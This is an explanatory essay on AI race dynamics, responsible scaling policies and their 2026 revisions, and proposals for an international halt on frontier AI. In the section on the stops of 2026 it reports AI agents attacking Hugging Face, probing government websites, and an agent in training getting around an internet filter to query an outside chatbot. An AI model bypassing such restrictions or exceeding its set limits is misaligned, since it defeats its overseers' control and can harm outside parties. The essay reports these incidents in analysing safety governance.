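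### Shutting down alone, or walking out together

Some critics want one leading company to shut down and say publicly that it did so because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe and it doesn't want to be responsible for the result. They expect this to alarm governments and show other companies that somebody is willing to stop. They admit that it probably wouldn't lead directly to good regulation, but think it has a better chance of working than racing with some safety research on the side.

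The critics are betting that a shutdown would change the payoffs of the race, either because a government would step in or because rivals would come to see winning as more dangerous. If the payoffs stayed fixed, as in a standard prisoner's dilemma, a company that shut down would only help its rivals win. One objection is that the most careful company would then do no more safety research. The critics answer that it could spend all its remaining money on coordination and on safety research with existing models. Others doubt that the public would understand the message, since people might think an unprofitable business was making excuses for its failure, though that is harder to believe of a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars.

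Employees could also act without their companies. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading company sign it. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signatures at each unnamed company and keep signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

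The pledge is a good solution to a stag hunt among researchers. Someone who would walk out with a thousand colleagues but not alone can sign without risking a lonely protest. It's less useful if most researchers would rather keep their jobs and salaries while others walk out, because nothing would force signatories to keep their word.

A walkout by researchers faces serious practical obstacles. Many researchers at American companies are foreigners, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The proposal does not fully solve the problem of checking where signatories work without alerting their employers. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would also need people from xAI. The commenter added that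 if progress depends mainly on computing power, losing researchers may not slow it much. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers but might not for much longer. If AI takes over AI research, as some forecasters expect in 2027, a walkout will lose most of its effect.

### Which game the developers say they are in

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about automated AI research. They said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't ask for a halt or, at that point, a slowdown.

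That pressure exists in both games. But people who only want a chance to win alone have little reason to ask for a way to slow everyone down, so the request fits a stag hunt better. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Stag hunters need this kind of confidence. The signatories are employees, though, and their companies may have different preferences.

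Amodei's September essay also leans towards assurance. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that governments might need to exempt such talks from some antitrust rules. Neither payoff table includes antitrust law, which could prevent two willing companies from reaching an agreement.

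Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Their statements are weak evidence that the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to slow down if the others did. In both tables, a developer that intends to continue does better if its rival stops, so it has a reason to praise a slowdown in either game.

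By November 30, Amodei was asking for legal enforcement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He wanted Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he did not want to rely on self-regulation because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

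That worry makes sense even if most developers are playing a stag hunt, because there are more than two of them. Suppose a company will stop only if it thinks there's at least an even chance that all five of its rivals will stop. If it thinks each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. So the company continues, even though it would like to stop and thinks each rival probably will. A law could help by making each company's promise to stop more believable.

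David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. If he is right, Anthropic may be asking for limits partly because they would hurt its competitors. Amodei's proposal to apply the law only to frontier developers partly addresses this objection, but a company near the front could still benefit from a law that slows everyone close to it.

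*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

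Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to go beyond a shared level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he did not say what the first limit should be and that rivals would have to trust each other's numbers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, publishing capabilities is much safer with an agreement. Without one, it could make a race more dangerous, because each team would learn exactly how much care it had to give up.

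### China

President Trump has described the race as "between China and us", according to The National. The objection that China would catch up during an American pause depends on how far behind China is. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project replies that a US slowdown would slow China too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies would gain less from distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers, because the American models would be weaker. The companies would also have worse algorithms and models to steal.

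An American halt would also slow China to the extent that Chinese progress relies on American work. Suppose the American lead is nine months and Chinese companies would advance at half their present speed without new American models to copy. A complete American stop could then last 18 months before China caught up. If Chinese companies lost no speed, it could last only nine. Slowing China would buy time, but a lasting halt would still require an agreement.

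An international halt would deal with this objection if China kept to it. Amodei worries that an authoritarian government might cheat in secret, so he wants any agreement to guard against that. Each government needs to believe that the other would comply and would rather see both stop than win alone. Coxon's remark about paranoia matters here because two governments in a stag hunt will race if each wrongly believes that the other prefers to win.

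### How rivals respond

Researchers can check whether companies respond to each other's releases and pauses. Release dates are public, and internal messages would show whether managers moved a date because of a competitor. Existing evidence shows that companies respond quickly to each other's promises. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, also reports that these three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September.

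There is less evidence about pauses. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and one critic contrasted this with Google, which released four new models between mid-October and November 18. But Amodei didn't announce the delay until November 30, so those releases weren't a response to the announcement. Google's behaviour since then will be a fairer test. If Google and OpenAI also delay their next models, the stag hunt will look more plausible. If they speed up to exploit the gap, that would support the prisoner's dilemma, although either company might have planned its schedule long before the announcement.

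One way to forecast how companies would act under a binding agreement is to see first whether they meet smaller obligations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. Anyone will be able to see whether they do. However, a company that hires an auditor on time might still break an agreement that made it lose its lead.

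Evidence can't settle how bad it would be for a rival to win. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction will accept far more danger to prevent it than someone who thinks it would be a disappointment. So two people could agree on how every company is likely to behave and still disagree about a halt.

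## Distrust of responsible scaling policies

Since 2023, many AI developers have published responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which set out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. These include some promises to stop, and outsiders can check whether companies have kept them. Researchers who believe a company will stop when its safeguards fall short can stay in technical work and help build those safeguards, while those who expect the company to rewrite the policy first have a reason to seek a stop imposed from outside.

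### How a policy works

ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP). *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* defines an RSP as a statement of which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

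Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, starts with capability thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

To decide how to test a new model, Anthropic first checks whether it is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. A model meets that standard if its performance on automated tests corresponds to at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in training and prompting have accumulated. Anthropic then runs the full tests and has to show that the model is safely below the threshold. If it can't, it must treat the model as having crossed it.

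A model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, which Anthropic groups into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-3, the company must make the model resist persistent attempts at misuse. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, from thieves who don't work for a government.

The last part of a responsible scaling policy is a promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

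### The dispute of 2023

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) is the best-known case for responsible scaling policies. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He sympathized with people who wanted a stop with no such condition, but thought that such a stop was unrealistic because companies and governments will give up possible future gains more readily than present ones.

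Hubinger distinguished between testing what a model could do if it tried and testing what it would try to do. He thought careful engineers could already do the first reliably, but nobody knew how to do the second. He described one way things could go well, though he did not expect it to happen by default. In it, companies promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments turn those promises into law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out hidden deception. Any company whose model might be able to take over must then pass a test based on that understanding or stop.

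Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of RSPs, took a more reluctant position in his post "We're Not Ready". If everyone had shared his view of the risks, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause. Since they didn't, he feared that campaigners would get a partial pause with large loopholes. According to a passage quoted in the comments on his later post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he preferred RSPs because people who disagree about how near the danger is might still agree to pause under stated conditions, and that agreement could lead to regulation. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he had a financial interest in the company. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another supporter, also argues that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation.

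Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards, criticized the whole framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He compared these policies with the methods of other dangerous industries, which begin by stating how much risk they will accept. American regulators, for example, require that a nuclear reactor's design keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. In its policy, Anthropic said only that certain accidents were "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

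Campos argued that without a number, nobody could say whether a threshold was in the right place. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at the point where AI could make most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing bioweapons as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if AI did this for only 10 percent of them. He also objected that the policies had no systematic way to search for unexpected dangers, and that companies would judge whether they had met their own standards. He wanted a panel chosen by an independent body to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model.

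In his reply, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but he judged them by whether they would make better regulation easier to pass later. The disagreement was partly about timelines. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments several chances to improve the rules, whereas Campos thought there was too little time for that.

### How the predictions turned out

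Hubinger was right that other companies would follow. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments also built on these frameworks, but most of the resulting laws require a company to publish and follow a framework and let the company decide what it contains.

The policies also changed what at least one company did. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time that January to work on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like an RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it harder to put off. He is less sure that this was the best use of everyone's effort.

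Hubinger's confidence in capability tests now looks less justified. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

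Suppose, for example, that one model in five is dangerous, and that 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass an easy biology test. A model that fails the test then has only a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, while one that passes has a 28 percent chance. A policy built on clear thresholds works badly with a probability like 28 percent, which is too high to ignore but too low to convince a sceptical government.

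Campos doubted that companies would make their policies more ambitious over time, and asked for an example of an industry that had done so within five years. Anthropic's record supports him on the higher safety levels. Early in 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post noted that the company still hadn't said what ASL-4 would require. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz was probably referring to changes like this when he complained, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

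Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) also offers some evidence on self-assessment, listing the company's lapses from the first year. Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company was candid about these lapses, but it also judged for itself that they had not made its models much more dangerous. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Outside reviewers can be harder to satisfy, as METR was with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

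Campos warned that an ASL-3 system could cause human extinction, citing estimates of up to 5 percent a year from some forecasters and AI safety researchers he had asked. Even at 5 percent a year, humanity had about a 93 percent chance of surviving the first 18 months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so its survival so far is only weak evidence against the estimate.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The table compares version 2.1 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0. Version 2.2 changed only the footnote on insiders.

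| Subject | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Plans that Anthropic will follow whatever rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Helping novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or stronger |
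| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | ASL-3 safeguards for more kinds of use; anything stronger is a recommendation |
| Automating AI research | Two thresholds, the higher needing security against theft by governments | One threshold, with security research, monitoring and alignment tests; security against governments is a recommendation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | A new threshold, with public reports on the risk |
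| Reporting | Key findings about each model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its promise to put stronger ones in place before going further, and with it the implied pledge to pause. In March 2025, it had written that the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Eleven months later, it said the measures at higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organization RAND, which says nobody can yet meet its strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable government hackers.

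Anthropic gave two further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Governments had also come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. Anthropic feared that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace, but it admitted that this danger had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added a reason for distrust from inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or pause, which would have hurt it badly and, as far as he could see, done little good. So he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment, but he expected the pressure to grow. He defended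 the new version by arguing that people assess risk more honestly when a frank answer doesn't automatically hurt the company.

That is a good argument against letting a company decide when its own penalty applies, but a weaker one for removing the penalty, since an outside body could make the decision. Version 3.0 moves slightly towards this by providing for outside reviewers, though Williams and Freund point out that it requires them only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.2, from April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, request a review and approve the reviewer.

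Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, mainly because such a promise makes going ahead more damaging to a company's reputation. They later saw the decision more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used an exception when the time came, or admitted that it wouldn't pause and published more about the risks. They preferred the third option, but feared that other companies would drop their promises without publishing more.

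Much of Karnofsky's defence supports the campaigners' case. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's rules, wrote that he doesn't believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. That is close to the campaigners' premise that the companies won't stop by themselves. He draws a different conclusion because he thinks the campaigners' remedy has even less political support. Critics in the comments replied that political support depends partly on what leading companies tell the public. One wrote that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon good rules, it should say so as loudly as possible.

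### Exceptions for a race

Even the early policies made exceptions for competition from rivals. METR's original proposal let a company continue past its own limits if other developers' work was dangerous enough and the company had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intense lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

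Campos called this exception the white knight clause. He argued that every leading developer considers itself better than some rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could say that they needed to stay in front to solve alignment, and Meta could say that it was preventing a concentration of power. If each company can excuse itself by pointing to another, the promise doesn't bind any of them.

Anthropic broadened its version of the clause over time, according to a footnote by Williams and Freund. The 2023 policy mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The pledge to pause had therefore been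 conditional for more than a year before Anthropic removed it.

Anthropic's policy used to start with strict requirements that the company could relax if its rivals were lax. Version 3.0 starts with weaker requirements, and Anthropic says it will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards, provided the cost is similar. But if every company waits for the others to become stricter, none of them will move first.

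Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. Some people hoped that the public would be alarmed if a company openly declared its own work unsafe. Karnofsky expected that nobody would react and that other companies would learn they could break such promises without consequences. One commenter attacked the reasoning behind all these exceptions, arguing that a company is cautious because of what it does, so one that speeds up to match a reckless rival is no longer cautious.

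### The alleged promise not to push the frontier

Some critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a second promise, that it would not advance the most capable AI. The evidence in the discussion of Karnofsky's post is second-hand. One commenter described what they "perceived to be a promise" not to push AI capabilities forward, and said that many Anthropic employees disputed that the company had broken it. Another wrote that early investors had believed Dario Amodei when he told them Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Neither commenter provided a document or named an investor.

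The accusation can still be checked against emails or presentations from Anthropic's early fundraising, which might show what Amodei said, to whom, and whether he promised never to build the best model or only hoped to avoid speeding up the race. Years later, people could easily confuse that promise with that hope. Without these documents, outsiders have only people's memories of private conversations, and some of those people are critics who already felt let down.

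The evidence about the pledge to pause is better, because the policy is public. The first commenter also reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, and had contrasted it with any vaguer promises about capabilities. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but he points out that the company could always revise the policy.

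One commenter said that many people had relied on the promise, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky thought this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made plans because of it. Established campaigners had trusted the policy less to begin with. According to a comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. Other commenters disagreed about whether there was good evidence that he had always doubted it.

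### The stops of 2026

Six months after Karnofsky doubted that any company would slow down because of an RSP, two companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's counterpart to an RSP is its Preparedness Framework. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). So it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter controls, which looks like an RSP working as intended.

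The longer stops followed misbehaviour by AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run of this training stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also suspended for several weeks the riskier simulated tasks it uses for reinforcement learning.

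OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits people set for it.

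These stops are evidence against the strongest form of distrust, the belief that a company will never give up commercial progress for safety. But most of them were short, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier models gain 14 points a year, so even a complete two-week stop would set a company back by only about half a point. Crossing a threshold also didn't keep Astra off the market. Axios reported on September 1 that OpenAI had placed the model at the critical level for cybersecurity and would give only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing a restricted version two days later.

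Incidents and publicity explain most of the stops better than written policies do. RSPs mainly tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, whereas the summer's stops followed things agents had done. Anthropic no longer had a pledge to pause when it suspended its training environments, though under an April clarification it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. The headline about rewriting OpenAI's safety rules also suggests that the company found its existing rules inadequate.

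The shelved release is harder to explain by publicity alone, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before any customer used the model, and pre-release testing is central to an RSP. Policies may also have helped indirectly by giving companies a reason to hire people who test and monitor models. Internal messages could show whether managers cited the framework, the risk of another scandal, or both. Without those messages, the best evidence that a written threshold led a company to stop work is the August 7 pause, which affected only part of the work on one model.

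Anthropic's more recent delay in pretraining its next model is longer than OpenAI's August pause, and nothing in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it. OpenAI's researchers have described the ideas behind another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one release doesn't seem to have ended work on its successors.

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, so the new policy will be tested sooner. Version 3.0 sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR estimates that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's time horizons suggest that progress was slower from 2018 to 2024 than in the more recent period it used as a baseline. If so, Anthropic may be closer to the threshold than the 1.8 figure implies, or past it.

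Under version 2.1, dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required security against theft by governments before Anthropic trained or deployed such a model. Version 3.0 calls for ambitious security projects, close monitoring and a report with outside review, while development continues. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic's next risk reports should show whether it thinks the threshold has been crossed and what it does in response.

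### Weaker promises and slower laws

Anyone can compare dated versions of a company's policy to see whether it weakened its promises. Anthropic weakened its promises about safeguards it would have needed in future, but not about those it already had. A claim about companies in general would require the same comparison for the other 11 frameworks. A company could also keep its wording and ignore it, so a full check needs evidence of what it did when a model came near a threshold.

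Campaigners also predict that voluntary policies will delay binding rules. In 2023, Campos expected companies to promote weak policies and policymakers to accept them, because the policies seemed to offer safety without any loss of progress. Karnofsky expected voluntary policies to speed up binding rules instead. He has found that officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, and that requiring something companies already do is much easier. Hubinger's hope that stronger laws would follow rested on the same idea.

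Company policies may have made it easier to require safety frameworks and also harder to argue for a limit on training. One critic in the 2026 discussion estimated that about 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans built on tests and conditional promises, when some of it could have supported a direct campaign for a slowdown. Another participant called this an overstatement, and someone from METR replied that very few METR staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to work there. Even if the estimate is right, nobody knows what such a campaign would have achieved. Karnofsky says he saw almost no political appetite for an immediate slowdown in those years.

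Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could make governments more or less inclined to regulate. Karnofsky thought that officials might dismiss its industry-wide recommendations as empty talk, since Anthropic wouldn't follow them alone, or might conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He considered both reactions largely justified. Researchers could ask legislators and their staff how they reacted, and whether a company's policy ever persuaded them to drop a stricter bill. Their answers would be better evidence than the order of events, because lawmakers who never wanted strict rules would also have settled for voluntary ones.

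## The belief that a halt can be won and would help

A researcher who has given up on alignment and distrusts the companies will campaign for a halt only if they also believe that governments could stop the development of more capable AI and that the world would be better off if they did. Without those beliefs, they may despair instead. Nobody has tried such a halt, so the evidence for both beliefs comes from draft treaties, other technologies and a few years of politics.

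### Why campaigners think governments might act

MIRI credited the release of ChatGPT with shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics take seriously. It thought public opinion would still have to shift much further before the world changed course. Nearly two years later, its governance team saw no government ready to act. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the full text of a possible treaty but admitted that the political will for it "does not exist today". They expect that will to develop once leaders understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

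MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft adds that governments often seem unwilling to adopt a policy right up until they adopt it. An alarming near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of AI among policymakers could change their minds. This argument is hard to refute, since support might always arrive next year. It is a good reason to have a treaty ready, though a weaker one for expecting anyone to sign it in time.

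In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger calls the barriers to a halt "political, not technical" and says there is no guarantee of overcoming them. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he sets the political challenges aside to concentrate on verification and incentives. But he thinks a halt that governments could verify would be easier to win, because politicians often cite competition with China as a reason not to stop. In *Stop AI Now*, he lists the steps he envisions: the United States decides to stop, it reaches an agreement with China, and the rest of the world joins. He expects the whole process to take a long time.

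Some people share the campaigners' fears but think campaigning can achieve less than the campaigners believe. One forum commenter argued that opponents of such a valuable technology will be outspent and outmanoeuvred unless the leaders of a superpower come to understand why nobody can safely win the race. The commenter saw a slim chance of getting that idea to such a leader. Another critic compared asking for a global treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a war between drug cartels, but had no better plan to offer when asked for one.

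### Limits on computing power

MIRI's draft shows what a halt would require. It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, but no more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

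Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the limit, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. Under the limit, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

The draft concentrates on specialized chips because inspectors can't watch every computer. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

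A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. A cluster of 16 would then perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that rate, it would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, 10²⁴ in four years, and 10²⁵, which is still less than GPT-4 took, in about 40 years. Someone cheating could get there sooner by linking many small clusters, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on training a model across scattered computers.

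The other reason for restricting research is that better algorithms would weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one of today's 10²⁵ runs after about 2.1 years, since 3^2.1 is about 10. A sudden advance could weaken the limits faster. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

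Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher working on a new idea is harder to detect than a data centre, which needs a lot of electricity and cooling. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work and that some of the verification methods might not be feasible.

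### Enforcement between states

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that acts only by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect facilities and update the limits. A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use targeted cyberattacks or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence.

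These penalties would work better against smaller countries than against the two superpowers, which matter most. If the council needs unanimity, an accused superpower could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft therefore commits both superpowers to checking on each other with their own intelligence services. Each would comply only as long as it believed the other was complying, or feared how the other would respond to cheating.

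MIRI modelled the draft's opening article on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in May 1995. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Most countries that could have built a bomb didn't, though historians can argue about how much of this restraint the treaty caused.

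The treaty has an obvious weakness as a precedent for a halt, because it let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep the weapons they already had. Under MIRI's draft, the two leading AI powers would give up superintelligence before either has it, while both still hope to gain from more powerful AI. In a forum debate about pausing AI in 2023, one sceptic offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years.

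An opponent suggested human cloning and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but conceded that neither was quite what the sceptic had in mind. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but a country that gives up superintelligence gets no substitute. The opponent's better reply was that AI is a strategic asset only if its owner can control it. If leaders believed that nobody could control it, they would have much less to give up than the nuclear powers did. So the value of the precedent depends on whether governments accept the campaigners' view of alignment.

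### Whether to keep the chips

MIRI would let countries keep their AI chips under supervision, but Krueger would get rid of the chips and the factories that make them. He says in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* that the idea came to him in 2023, when he realized that progress depended on enormous investment in hardware. Only TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. It needs machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, using lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments could buy out the companies involved and pay people to hand in chips that inspectors hadn't found.

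Krueger argues that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. A reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC altogether, since it also makes chips for phones and laptops. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI chips differ enough from phone chips that inspectors could let a factory make phone chips but not AI chips. Another reader thought Krueger's plan was "basically impossible" and feared it would cripple technological progress in general.

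Krueger's plan would be much harder to break than MIRI's agreement because it would get rid of the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding them could take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to respond without a war. A country that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would already have the chips to train a dangerous model within months, and one bent on cheating might not give the year's notice that MIRI's draft requires. But Krueger's plan is also likely to be harder to win. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, which they hope makes the agreement easier to accept.

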